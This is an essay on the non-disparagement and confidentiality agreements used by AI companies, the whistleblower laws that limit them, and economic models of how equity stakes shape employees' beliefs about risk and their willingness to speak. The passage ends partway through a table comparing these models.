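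Sutskever's case shows how hard it is to interpret a statement made under these conditions. *Sutskever had US$4B stake in OpenAI during board coup* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that his vested stake was worth $4 billion in November 2023. He still helped dismiss Altman that month, though he soon publicly regretted it. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial". He may have believed it, but he also had billions of dollars in the company, and if the mutual promise already bound him, he could not have published the opposite opinion.

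At first it was unclear whether all the other former staff had received the memo. *Non-Disparagement Canaries* counted more than 500 who might have signed non-disparagement agreements, only five of whom had publicly reported their release when the post appeared. The post invited former staff to declare that no such agreement bound them, so that silence from the others would suggest they were still bound. Its title refers to warrant canaries, which are public statements that a company has received no secret government demand for data, and which the company removes if it receives one. A reader of *OpenAI Fallout* suspected that OpenAI had released some people for publicity and left out its best-known safety researchers.

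Piper disagreed, and her evidence is better. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the memo told her afterwards that OpenAI had released them, and many others confirmed it later. She saw nothing these people had in common that would have let the company single them out. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received a release email, apart from those with mutual clauses. People who had left earlier did not reliably get one, but could be released by writing to the personnel department. She was not surprised that most recipients said nothing in public.

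One former employee's story explains some of that quiet. The email freed this person, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, from the ban on criticism, but they were unsure whether they could mention that the agreement had existed, so they said nothing until they had asked for and received permission. Some recipients were told that OpenAI was "releasing" them from the clauses, and others that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. Mowshowitz doubted that either version was legally binding, since the company could change its mind, and noted that the memo did not mention OpenAI's power to exclude people from tender offers. He advised former staff to sell their equity at the next opportunity.

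People worried about who was still bound because former OpenAI staff had taken jobs judging AI companies from outside, some of them at government safety institutes. *Non-Disparagement Canaries* questioned whether anyone could evaluate or regulate AI while legally barred from criticising one of the leading developers. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed a non-disparagement agreement himself, replied that such jobs rarely involve public criticism, and that several of them require the holder to give up lab equity anyway. Another commenter answered that an evaluation in which OpenAI did much worse than its competitors might count as disparagement. That seems the stronger point, because a safety institute might have to publish such a comparison. Nobody in the discussion offered an example of the clause changing what a report said.

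### What former staff did next

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after the memo, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them were or had been at OpenAI. Three eminent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. It asked companies to accept four principles:

1. Make no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and don't punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
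2. Set up an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
3. Let staff raise concerns publicly too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Don't retaliate against people who reveal confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

Although the first principle deals with non-disparagement, the signatories blamed "broad confidentiality agreements" for preventing them from voicing their concerns. The May memo had not changed confidentiality obligations. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* discussed how little detail they had given. The letter lists human extinction as a possible outcome but gives no probability and describes no incident. The Decoder noted that OpenAI had set up an anonymous hotline for concerns and a new safety committee that included Altman. That summer, whistleblowers complained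 to the US securities regulator about the agreements.

All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, while five of the seven former employees gave their names. The only current employee of any company to sign by name, Neel Nanda, worked at Google DeepMind. The memo had just promised that nobody would lose vested equity for speaking, but current OpenAI employees still had unvested equity and a salary to lose, and a manager to answer to. The numbers of signatories are tiny, but the pattern is what one would expect if current employment discouraged speech more than the exit agreements did.

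The next joint statement came in April 2025, in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had brought against the company. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, reported that the twelve had sought permission to file a brief through Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor. They objected to OpenAI's plan to become an ordinary for-profit business, arguing that it would "fundamentally violate its mission" if its nonprofit parent gave up control (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight*, 2025). One of them, Todor Markov, called Altman a "person of low integrity" and, according to The Decoder, alleged, citing the confidentiality agreements, that Altman had misled staff.

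The court refused the twelve former employees permission to file their amicus brief. A contributor to *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied* suggested that what employees had later relied on might not matter, because the case seemed to depend on what Musk and OpenAI had promised each other in the early days. Fortune reported that several of the twelve signed another open letter against the restructuring less than two weeks after the filing.

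### Did the release make people speak?

Thirteen former OpenAI employees are named on the 2024 letter, the 2025 brief, or both. Kokotajlo never signed the exit agreement, and Gretchen Krueger, who appears on the brief, was never subject to it. The memo could therefore have freed at most 11 of them to sign either document, about 2% of the 500 or more people who may have been bound. Some of the 11 may have left after May 2024 and never faced the old terms.

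This small figure could overstate or understate how many people the agreements silenced. Some people would have spoken anyway. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on the long-term risks of AI, wrote on 17 May 2024, six days before the memo, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Others may have had something to say in 2021 that was out of date by 2024, or may have spoken privately to officials and reporters.

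Krueger resigned on 14 May and criticised OpenAI soon afterwards. Mowshowitz credits her criticism to the company's new policy. She had no earlier non-disparagement promise to be released from, but she left in the weeks when the old policy collapsed, so she may never have had to choose between keeping her equity and criticising the company. The change could have helped many people who left later in the same way, and a count of released signers would not include them.

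Several other things changed at the same time. The press was suddenly interested. There was also more to criticise, because OpenAI had lost both leaders of its long-term risk team and disbanded it. *Fortune* reported that the team had never received the computing power the company had publicly promised. The number of former employees grew each year. The restructuring gave the brief's signatories something concrete to oppose, and a law professor filed it for them. By then some of them could have sold equity in the December 2024 tender offer, which would have left them with less to lose.

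Comparing the people OpenAI released with those it didn't, over the same months, could in principle separate the effect of the release from all this. But the unreleased group consists of Sutskever and perhaps a few leaders of Anthropic, who have other reasons to be careful about what they say about a competitor. People who never signed are another possible comparison group, but many of them left early, with little or no equity.

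Signers' accounts of the effect are mixed. The signer who went to METR couldn't recall fear of financial penalties ever affecting a decision, and thought having signed mattered mainly because they wanted to be known as someone who keeps agreements. In this person's experience, confidentiality discouraged criticism most, followed by the informal ways labs can make life harder for critics and their colleagues, and the wish to be a neutral expert rather than a campaigner. This testimony is useful, but it comes from someone who had already sold all their equity. Hilton thought some signers might have felt quite constrained and others might not have noticed the clause when they signed.

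*‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 with about $700,000 in shares that he couldn't yet sell. By the next morning, he had posted that the leading labs were overvalued. His argument was about revenue, not about whether the labs were reckless.

The documents and interviews show that the threat existed and that most of the people who faced it signed. They don't show how many signers had a criticism to make, or how many of those would have voiced it if they hadn't signed. Researchers could ask the 500 both questions in an anonymous survey.

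The case offers even less evidence about private beliefs, partly because most staff first saw the terms on their way out, after they had formed their views of the risk. Terms they didn't know about couldn't have influenced those views. A person who has promised never to criticise a company, and still owns part of it, could later come to think better of it, but no signer has reported that happening. The agreements could also have affected the beliefs of people who stayed, without any motivated reasoning. If colleagues who left in 2021 because they were worried could never explain why, the staff still at OpenAI in 2023 were estimating the risk without some of the most relevant testimony.

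## Contract terms and speech laws at AI companies since 2024

Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that it, like OpenAI, had used non-disparagement terms. In October 2026, two people who had resigned from Google DeepMind revealed that some British contracts there contained a lifelong ban on disparaging the company. Anthropic says it never tied its terms to vested equity, and the dispute at Google concerns only the ban. Both cases therefore bear on whether a clause can silence people when no large sum of money depends on it.

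### Anthropic's severance agreements

During the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, a forum user alleged that Anthropic had made departing staff sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied publicly that the company had routinely included non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June.

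Severance is money a company offers a departing employee, usually a few weeks' or months' pay, in exchange for a release of claims. Suppose Petra earns $400,000 a year and her company offers her three months' salary. If she refuses to sign, she loses $100,000. Under OpenAI's old terms, refusing would have put $9 million of her vested equity at risk. Many lab employees could afford to turn down $100,000 to keep the right to criticise. Still, most people offered severance have just lost their jobs, and they may include people the company pushed out after a quarrel about safety. One person who left Anthropic in mid-2023 reported never receiving such an offer, so the terms did not reach everyone who left.

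The secrecy of the agreements caused more anger than the ban on criticism. McCandlish wrote that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" on the point. A former employee replied that theirs had clearly forbidden them to mention that it existed. McCandlish then said that Anthropic did not deny having offered confidential agreements, and that everyone could now talk about them. Like OpenAI's, some of these agreements had kept outsiders from learning why a former employee was quiet.

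He also promised that Anthropic would not enforce the old terms against anyone who raised concerns about safety. The former employee later reported a release that covered every kind of criticism, but it wasn't clear whether others would get the same. Limiting the promise to safety could matter, because a remark that the company exaggerates its revenue, for example, probably wouldn't be protected.

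A startup founder who joined the discussion defended Anthropic. He had received two severance templates for his own business, one from an investor and one from a leading law firm, and both contained non-disparagement and secrecy clauses. That makes it more likely that Anthropic's lawyers copied standard wording than that its leaders set out to silence anyone, but a copied clause restricts the person who signs it just as much. Anthropic also said nothing publicly when OpenAI's terms became a scandal that May, and spoke up only after others had raised the matter.

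Anthropic later promised, in the October 2024 version of its safety policy, not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that could discourage staff, candidates or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns. The same policy let staff report breaches anonymously, according to the May 2025 copy of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, describes its governance commitments as "similar to" the earlier ones. It also calls the framework voluntary and says that the company will keep updating it. Anthropic has rewritten the policy several times, so a former employee would be safer with a signed release than with the policy's promise.

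### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026 after three years because of the company's growing work for the American and Israeli militaries. She told the BBC on 21 October that her contract, at least in principle, forbade her to criticise Google for life. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had quit earlier that month for similar reasons, posted the clause the same day. It came from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He complained that it "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for legally protected whistleblowing. He said he had raised this formally with the company in September and nothing had changed.

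DeepMind's document, like OpenAI's "release", had a title that suggested something milder than a ban on criticism. One objection to OpenAI's agreement is that the company gave nothing new in return for a signature. That objection is weaker against DeepMind's clause because the clause was part of the terms of employment, though other legal objections remain.

Liguori's interview prompted her former colleagues to check their own contracts, and some found the same wording. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984", after George Orwell's novel. Two current employees spoke anonymously to *The Washington Post*. One of them argued, in an interview quoted by NDTV, that the public often learns about the harms of AI only through statements by staff.

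Google answered in two steps. On 30 October an executive told staff internally that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently changed its terms for new hires, removing the "post-termination aspect" of the clause. This left three groups in different positions:

| Who | While employed | After leaving |
|---|---|---|
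| New hires | Ban on criticism | No ban |
| Current staff on existing contracts | Ban on criticism | Ban still in the contract, with a promise not to enforce it |
| People who have already left | – | Ban still in the contract, with the same promise |

Current staff asked Google to delete the clause from existing contracts as well. English courts can sometimes hold a company to a promise not to enforce a clause when someone has relied on that promise. But a former employee would have to go to court to find out whether the promise was binding, and later management could announce a change of mind. A DeepMind researcher who thinks the company is reckless must still resign before saying so in public, whether she joined in 2024 or more recently.

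It is unclear how much the clause had silenced staff before October. *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* (Paul, 2026) reports that Kirsch wrote that staff were scared to speak about AI safety because their contracts forbade public criticism. But some staff learned they had the clause only after Liguori's interview, so it can't have been what kept them quiet before then. In IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*, Liguori describes feeling watched and says colleagues feared for their careers, which staff could feel even without such a clause. She and Kirsch both spoke despite the clause, although they did so after resigning and mainly criticised military work rather than the risk of extinction.

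### Meta, xAI and OpenAI's newer terms

Meta has shown that a company can enforce a non-disparagement clause. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, signed a severance agreement containing one in 2017 and published a critical memoir in March 2025. Within days, an emergency arbitrator, a private judge Meta could call on under the agreement, ordered her to stop promoting the book and disparaging the company. The arbitrator did not decide whether her claims were true, and under such a clause did not need to. Wynn-Williams was not an AI researcher, and her complaints were about Facebook's conduct in China and its executives' behaviour, but a former member of Meta's AI staff who had signed a similar clause would have good reason to take it seriously.

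In August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before a planned move to OpenAI. This is the company's best-known dispute with a former employee, but we can learn little from it about what xAI's staff may say about its safety record.

OpenAI dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers in 2024 and published its whistleblowing policy that year. In July 2025, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders who want to raise concerns, began a campaign for other AI companies to publish theirs, which more than 35 people and groups signed. When Anthropic released part of its own policy, the nonprofit asked, among other things, how far it covered contractors and research partners, and what legal basis Anthropic had for stating that the law protects staff who report breaches of its safety policy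 internally. The legal question is fair because a company can call a complaint legally protected when no statute protects it.

### Why a clause that may be void still keeps people quiet

One of the anonymous DeepMind employees doubted that a court would enforce the lifetime ban, but expected it to work anyway: "If it's not enforceable then the reason is to basically intimidate people." An unenforceable ban may not be meant to intimidate, since companies also keep bad clauses out of habit. The case where the ban is unenforceable can be worked through with numbers.

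Suppose Petra has signed such a clause and wants to publish a critical article. She thinks there is a 3% chance that the company will sue, and she is nearly certain that she would win. Even so, she might spend $200,000 on lawyers and a year worrying. Her expected legal bill is $6,000, for an article that earns her nothing. She may also be overestimating the chance of a lawsuit, because she can't find out how often the company lets such articles pass. Whether or not a court would enforce the clause, she can infer from it that the company minds public criticism, and the company's managers will be asked for a reference when she next applies for a job.

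Some people, like the former OpenAI employee who moved to METR, care more about keeping their word than about any penalty, so learning that the promise was void won't comfort them.

American regulators have accepted this reasoning in narrower settings, judging that the threat alone is enough to do harm. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces US law on workers' collective rights, ruled on the severance agreements of a hospital called McLaren Macomb. It held that an employer breaks the law merely by offering an agreement with an overly broad ban. The law firm WSGR explains that this holds even if the employee never signs and the employer never tries to enforce it, because the offer itself has "coercive potential". In 2015 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a confidentiality form, although it knew of nobody the form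 had stopped from coming forward. Neither regulator measured how many people such documents silence.

### The companies' reasons

AI companies have secrets worth protecting, such as how they train a model or which attacks get past its safeguards. Publishing those attacks could itself be dangerous. This is a strong argument for non-disclosure agreements but a weak one for banning criticism.

The better argument for non-disparagement agreements concerns dismissals. A dismissed employee may tell a one-sided story, and the company often can't answer without exposing personal details or inviting a lawsuit. A paid agreement that both sides stay silent may suit everyone. The founder who defended Anthropic made this argument, and it seems reasonable for a single dispute that ends with a payment. It doesn't explain why a research engineer who leaves DeepMind on good terms should have to avoid criticizing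 the company for life.

Companies can also point to their internal reporting channels. Google says it has dedicated channels and strict policies against retaliation. In 2024, an Anthropic employee described that company's anonymous line. Staff could report through an outside platform, even after leaving, and use a password to read replies without giving their name. Reports went either to the officer responsible for the safety policy, at the time McCandlish, or to the board, where Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, handled them. The employee agreed that this could be awkward for someone with concerns about the chief executive and offered to suggest another board member.

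Both recipients were co-founders, and a co-founder's stake was worth about $20 billion at the 2026 listing. They may have judged every report fairly, but an internal channel does not remove the influence of equity when the people who receive the reports own more of it than anyone else. The channel does let Petra describe a failed test in full, which she could never do in a newspaper, to a colleague with the power to delay the model.

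### Which laws would protect a leaver's warning

Petra's risk estimate has risen, and she resigns. She wants to tell the public, "I put extinction at 20% and my employer is too relaxed," but she has signed a non-disparagement agreement. As far as she knows, no one has broken the law. Several laws limit such agreements, but they differ in what they let her talk about and to whom.

| Law | Status | Subject it covers | Whom she may tell |
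|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | In force since 2011 | Possible breaches of securities law | SEC staff |
| Silenced No More Act (California) | In force since 2022 | Unlawful acts in the workplace | Anyone |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Catastrophic danger, or breaches of the act itself | Certain officials and people inside the company |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | A bill | AI-related lawbreaking, or failure to deal with a serious danger | Officials, Congress, the employer |
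| Employment Rights Act 1996, section 43J (UK) | In force | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health or safety, and some other wrongs | The employer or a regulator; the public under conditions |
| Whistleblower directive (EU) | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 | Breaches of EU law | The employer or authorities; the public under conditions |

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In a letter to the SEC's chair that became public in July 2024, whistleblowers invoked the rule against OpenAI. They alleged that its agreements made no exception for reports to the SEC, required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made them waive US government rewards for successful tips. They asked the SEC to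 fine OpenAI for each improper agreement. OpenAI responded that its policy protected staff who made lawful disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

The complaint was legally plausible, since the SEC had penalised a private energy company, Monolith Resources, in 2023 for making departing staff waive whistleblower rewards. It was still an allegation, and the SEC doesn't normally say whether it is investigating one. The rule doesn't protect Petra's sentence, because a low opinion of her employer's caution is not evidence of securities fraud. She would need something like proof that the company had told investors a model passed a test it had failed. Even then, the rule would protect only what she told the SEC, not what she told the newspaper. Anthropic's listing makes such a case easier to imagine, because the company now makes formal statements about its risks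 to potential investors.

California's Silenced No More Act bars employers from using non-disparagement terms to stop employees from telling anyone about harassment, discrimination or other conduct they reasonably believe is unlawful. It also gives employees at least five business days to consider a separation agreement, roughly what OpenAI's seven-day deadline allowed. The Act doesn't protect an employee who complains that a company takes extinction risk too lightly, because that is not unlawful workplace conduct.

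SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI models, protects staff who report that a developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if an AI model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model escaping its developer's control. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who reported monthly updates.

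SB 53 also protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models might not be covered, and it is unclear whether someone who has already left would be. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company. The law doesn't protect Petra if she puts her 20% estimate in a blog post, but it probably does if she works on safety and sends the attorney general the test results behind the estimate before resigning.

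Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. It would extend similar protection nationwide. Like SB 53, it covers reports of a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if no law was broken, and no agreement could waive the rights it creates. The bill would protect Petra if she wrote to a senator, but she would still have no protection if she went to the press.

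The labour board's 2023 ruling limiting non-disparagement and confidentiality terms protects AI lab staff less than its language suggests. Jenner & Block's *NLRB Limits Employers’ Use of Non-Disparagement and Confidentiality Provisions in Employment-Related Agreements* ties the ruling to employees' rights to act together, which mostly concern pay and working conditions rather than forecasts of human extinction. Managers generally don't have those rights. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the result without endorsing the board's decision to abandon its earlier, more lenient test.

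British law comes closest to covering the DeepMind staff. Section 43J voids a contract term to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, which can concern danger to anyone's health or safety even if no crime is involved. Petra's sentence might still not qualify. The Court of Appeal held in *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018) that a disclosure needs enough factual content to show the wrong or danger it alleges, and "20%" and "too relaxed" contain hardly any. The danger must also exist already or be "likely", which an appeal tribunal in *Kraus v Penna* (2003) read as more probable than not. A 20% risk falls short of that. But *Kraus* concerned a breach of legal duty, and Petra's lawyer could argue that a person facing a one-in-five chance of death is in danger now.

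If she goes to the press, she must meet further conditions. Broadly, she must reasonably believe that what she says is substantially true, act reasonably, and not act for personal gain. She must usually also have raised the matter with her employer or a regulator first, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. The law relaxes some of these conditions for exceptionally serious failures. Extinction would be serious enough, but she would still need facts to support her claim. A formal complaint like the one Kirsch made in September can help someone meet these conditions later.

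The EU directive also protects former workers, and lets people go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. It covers only breaches of EU law, which since August 2026 has included the AI Act. That act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". If Petra worked in Paris and had reason to think that her employer had skipped a required assessment, she could turn "too relaxed" into a report of a breach, but her percentage alone would not be enough. DeepMind's London staff can't normally rely on the directive because the United Kingdom has left the EU.

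None of these laws therefore securely protects Petra's original sentence, which her contract forbids. The gap is partly deliberate. Legislators wanted to protect specific information that an official could check, and nobody can check a probability of extinction. But if the company has complied with every rule, an official who receives her warning may have no power to act on it. The useful thing to do would then be to persuade the public that the rules are too weak, and the laws protect that speech least.

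The laws also let her take test results to certain officials, who may keep them confidential, but not to the public. Removing the non-disparagement agreement would at least let her state her 20% estimate openly without revealing the company's secrets. Google no longer holds new hires to such an agreement after they leave, but its current London staff were still asking for the same change in November 2026.

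## What economic theory predicts about paid insiders' beliefs and speech

If Petra's company deleted every ban on criticism tomorrow, she could still lose money by calling it reckless. An economist would describe her choice with a simple rule. She speaks if

value of speaking > (chance of losing the stake × size of the stake) + career cost

If her stake is worth $10 million and she sees a 5% chance that speaking out would cost her all of it, the expected cost is $500,000. If she also expects to lose $300,000 in pay because other labs would be wary of hiring her, she speaks only if doing so is worth more than $800,000 to her. That value can include a clear conscience and whatever good she thinks the warning would do.

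The expected loss understates how bad the gamble is for someone with nearly all her wealth in one company. Suppose Petra has $500,000 in savings besides her stake, and each doubling of her wealth matters equally to her (a common assumption in economics). A 5% chance of losing the stake is then as bad as losing about $1.5 million for certain. If she first sells half her stake, that figure drops to about $330,000. It falls by much more than her expected loss, which only halves, because she would keep the money from the sale even if she lost the rest of the stake.

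The chance of loss also depends on the kind of equity. Suppose $3 million of Petra's stake is unvested, and she sees a 60% chance that the company would dismiss her for criticising it. Speaking out would then cost her an expected $1.8 million in unvested equity. Her $7 million of vested equity, at a 5% chance of loss, adds $350,000, and shares she has already sold add nothing. So people should speak most freely soon after they resign, because they have already lost their unvested equity. The signatures on the 2024 open letter are consistent with this.

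Removing one penalty for speaking changes the behavior only of people who were already close to speaking. Without the threat to her equity, Petra's threshold falls from $800,000 to $300,000. A colleague who values speaking at $400,000 will now talk, but one who values it at $50,000 still won't. That leaves two explanations for why so few former OpenAI staff spoke up after the company released them: either few of them valued speaking highly, or they still had too much to lose. The rule also applies to each statement separately. Petra risks almost nothing by saying "AI carries serious risks", so the rule predicts many vague remarks as well as silence.

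### "They would die too"

A common objection is that equity can't make lab staff careless about extinction, because they would die too and the money would be no use to them.

The objection is right about what Petra wants, but she is choosing whether to give one warning, which will probably change very little, not whether to be rich or alive. To weigh that warning against money, she needs to put a dollar value on a small change in her risk of death. *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), a blog post, quotes the standard illustration. If employers must pay lumberjacks an extra $1,000 a year for work that kills one in 1,000 of them, the value of a statistical life is $1 million. The post then rejects this story because the economist Peter Dorman has convinced its writer that dangerous jobs don't pay such premiums.

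The value Petra puts on her survival doesn't need to be accurate, though. If she values it at $20 million and her warning lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million, her private gain is $20, against an expected loss of $500,000 in equity. If she valued survival a hundred times more highly, the gain would still be only $2,000. At $20 million, her warning would have to cut the risk by 2.5 percentage points for her gain to equal her expected loss.

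A few people do have influence on that scale, such as a co-founder with a $20 billion stake who can delay a dangerous model. Extra money matters little to someone that rich, so he might value his survival at ten times his fortune, or $200 billion. A delay that cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point is then worth $2 billion to him, enough to offset a 10% fall in the value of his stake. The objection is strong in his case, but it weakens if he expects a rival to release a similar model anyway, because the delay would then cut the risk by much less than a point.

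The objection is also strong for people who care about strangers. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million saves, on average, 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people. At the full cost of $800,000, that is $100 a life, and many people who saw the choice that way would speak. But the one in a million is a guess, and if Petra's warning is one of hundreds and lowers the risk by only one in a billion, the cost is $100,000 a life. Concern for strangers can also keep her quiet if she thinks she does more good by staying and arguing inside the company.

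The same arithmetic gives Petra little personal reason to correct a mistaken belief that extinction is unlikely. The mistake barely affects her own chances of survival, because she could have done so little to prevent extinction, whereas wrongly believing that her car's brakes work could kill her within a week. Believing that extinction is unlikely also makes every working day more pleasant. Because she would die too, she has a further reason to avoid thinking about the risk.

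### Beliefs that make a job bearable

George Akerlof and William Dickens modelled this kind of comfort in 1982. They assumed that workers dislike feeling afraid, have some control over what they believe, and tend to keep beliefs they have adopted. In a summary by FEE, an American free-market foundation, higher wages draw workers into hazardous jobs, and the workers then convince themselves the jobs are safe and don't buy safety equipment.

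Suppose a worker's job carries a 2% chance of an accident that would cost him $100,000, an expected loss of $2,000. After a year, equipment that prevents the accident goes on sale for $1,500. A worker who acknowledges the danger buys it, but he has also spent a year afraid, which he would have paid $800 to avoid, so his total cost is $2,300. A worker who has convinced himself that he is safe never buys the equipment and bears only the $2,000 expected loss. Denial costs him $300 less, even though the equipment is worth buying. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, point out that the workers in this model judge the danger correctly when they take the job and know that they will later misjudge it.

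Fear of extinction isn't particular to people who work at an AI lab, because extinction would kill schoolteachers as well as engineers. Petra's job adds the discomfort of helping to build the technology, so guilt has to replace fear in the model. With that change, the model predicts that her estimate of the risk falls after she joins. In the model, equity gives her a reason to join and stay, but its current value doesn't affect her beliefs, so selling her shares wouldn't restore her old estimate.

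Workers in ordinary jobs clearly keep some sense of danger. Econlib's *Job Safety* describes a survey of 496 workers, in which more people called their jobs dangerous in industries with higher injury rates. Only 24% did so in the safest industries, such as women's outerwear manufacturing. The same pattern would appear, though, if every worker estimated the risk at half its true level. Injuries are also frequent and visible, so workers get feedback about them that nobody can get about extinction.

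A rival account explains insiders' beliefs by who stays in the job, without any self-deception. *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* cites Viscusi (1979), who found that workers in high-risk jobs behaved as if they took the jobs without fully understanding the danger, learned about it from experience, and quit if the pay didn't make up for it.

### Beliefs that are pleasant to hold

In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, people enjoy looking forward to good things, so optimism makes them happier now but also leads them to make worse decisions. The model assumes that people come to hold, without noticing, the beliefs that maximise their average happiness over a lifetime.

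Their central result is that a little optimism nearly always makes people better off. Suppose that understating a risk by *b* points gives Petra 10*b* units of comfort but loses her *b*² units through bad decisions. One point of optimism gains her 10 units and loses her 1. The best amount is 5 points, which gains her 50 and loses her 25. If bad decisions did four times as much harm, the best amount would be only 1.25 points. So we should expect people to be most accurate where their errors harm them personally, and Petra bears hardly any of the harm from misjudging the risk of extinction.

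People in this model can't believe in impossible payoffs. Someone may overrate her chance of winning a lottery, but only if she has a ticket. They also like investments that usually lose a little and occasionally pay enormously, and will accept them even when they lose money on average. Startup equity can closely resemble such an investment.

Mayraz (2008), in *Priors and Desires*, drops the trade-off between comfort and mistakes. In his model, what a person stands to gain tilts her beliefs directly:

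ln(believed odds) = ln(odds the evidence supports) + ψ × (payoff if things go well − payoff if they go badly)

Here ψ (psi) is the strength of the tilt. It is zero for someone whose wishes don't affect her beliefs, positive for an optimist and negative for a pessimist, whose estimate of the danger rises with her stake. The odds refer to things going well. Suppose the evidence supports a 15% risk of catastrophe and ψ is just large enough that a $10 million stake lowers Petra's estimate to 5%. No one has measured ψ for lab staff, so the table shows only the shape of the effect.

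| Petra's stake | Her estimate of the risk |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| $5 million, after selling half | 9% |
| $10 million | 5% |
| $20 million, after the price doubles | 1.5% |

The last row probably exaggerates the effect, because a second $10 million matters less to most people than the first. Still, it illustrates the model's strangest prediction, that news with no bearing on safety can change a safety estimate. In Mayraz's example, an optimist whose picnic depends on a friend getting well becomes more confident that the sun will shine once the friend recovers.

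The bias is smaller in percentage points when the evidence indicates a lower risk. If the evidence indicated a 2% risk, the same $10 million would lower Petra's estimate only to 0.6%, but that would still take her below the 1% release limit in the earlier example.

The bias in Mayraz's model depends on Petra's current stake, so it disappears when she sells. Kovach's 2015 thesis instead models a bias that comes from past actions: people overweight the possibilities in which those actions turn out well. Petra's decision to join the lab would therefore still bias her after she sells her shares. But the sale is also a past action, so she would like to believe that the company was overvalued, and she may start to take bad news about it more seriously.

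### Denial that spreads through a company

In all these models, Petra deceives herself on her own. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, models colleagues who work on the same project and all gain or lose by its outcome. Everyone sees the same warning, and each person either accepts it or explains it away. Those who explain it away feel better while they wait for the outcome, but they continue a project that they should stop.

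Denial spreads when it hurts others. If a colleague's optimism merely makes her work harder on a harmless project, an employee benefits and can face bad news more easily. If it leads the colleague to push ahead with something ruinous, the truth becomes more frightening for the employee to face and to admit. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

His condition for the second case can be written with four quantities. Let *q* be the chance of good news, *G* the gain per person if the project is sound, *B* the loss per person if it is not, and *d* the share of each person's payoff that depends on colleagues. Realism and collective denial can then each sustain itself, at least when people value hope neither too little nor too much, if

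(1 − *q*) × (*G* + *B*) < *d* × *B*

Suppose bad news has a 10% chance, and the gain and the loss are both 10. The left side is 2. If 80% of Petra's payoff depends on her colleagues, the right side is 8 and the condition holds. If only 10% of it depends on them, the right side is 1 and the condition fails. When the condition holds, two labs with identical staff, pay and evidence could settle into opposite views, so an outsider could learn nothing about their equity plans from a difference between their average risk estimates.

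Bénabou's list of the groups most at risk resembles a description of an AI lab. It includes ventures with new, complex technology that usually pay off but could end in disaster, and people with few ways out and a lot of money they can't withdraw. It also includes problems too large for one person to affect, such as global warming. He calls people more "vested" in a group when their fortunes are more closely tied to it, whatever their vesting schedule.

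He also predicts that beliefs mostly pass from managers to workers, because workers can lose their jobs through a manager's mistakes, while workers' mistakes do little to the manager. At a lab, that would make the founders' equity a more important influence on beliefs than Petra's. But workers don't always adopt their managers' denial. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while working engineers, who depended on the same programme, put it at roughly 1 in 100.

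A group in this position does better if it protects dissenters before bad news arrives, because afterwards nobody will want to listen to them. A secret non-disparagement agreement has the opposite effect, because it removes one way an ignored warning could get back to the people who ignored it.

None of these economists wrote about AI staff. Extended to equity, their models lead to different predictions for someone who still works at the company:

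| Model | Unvested equity | Vested, not yet sold | Sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akerlof and Dickens | Biases her by keeping her in the job | No further bias | Bias remains |
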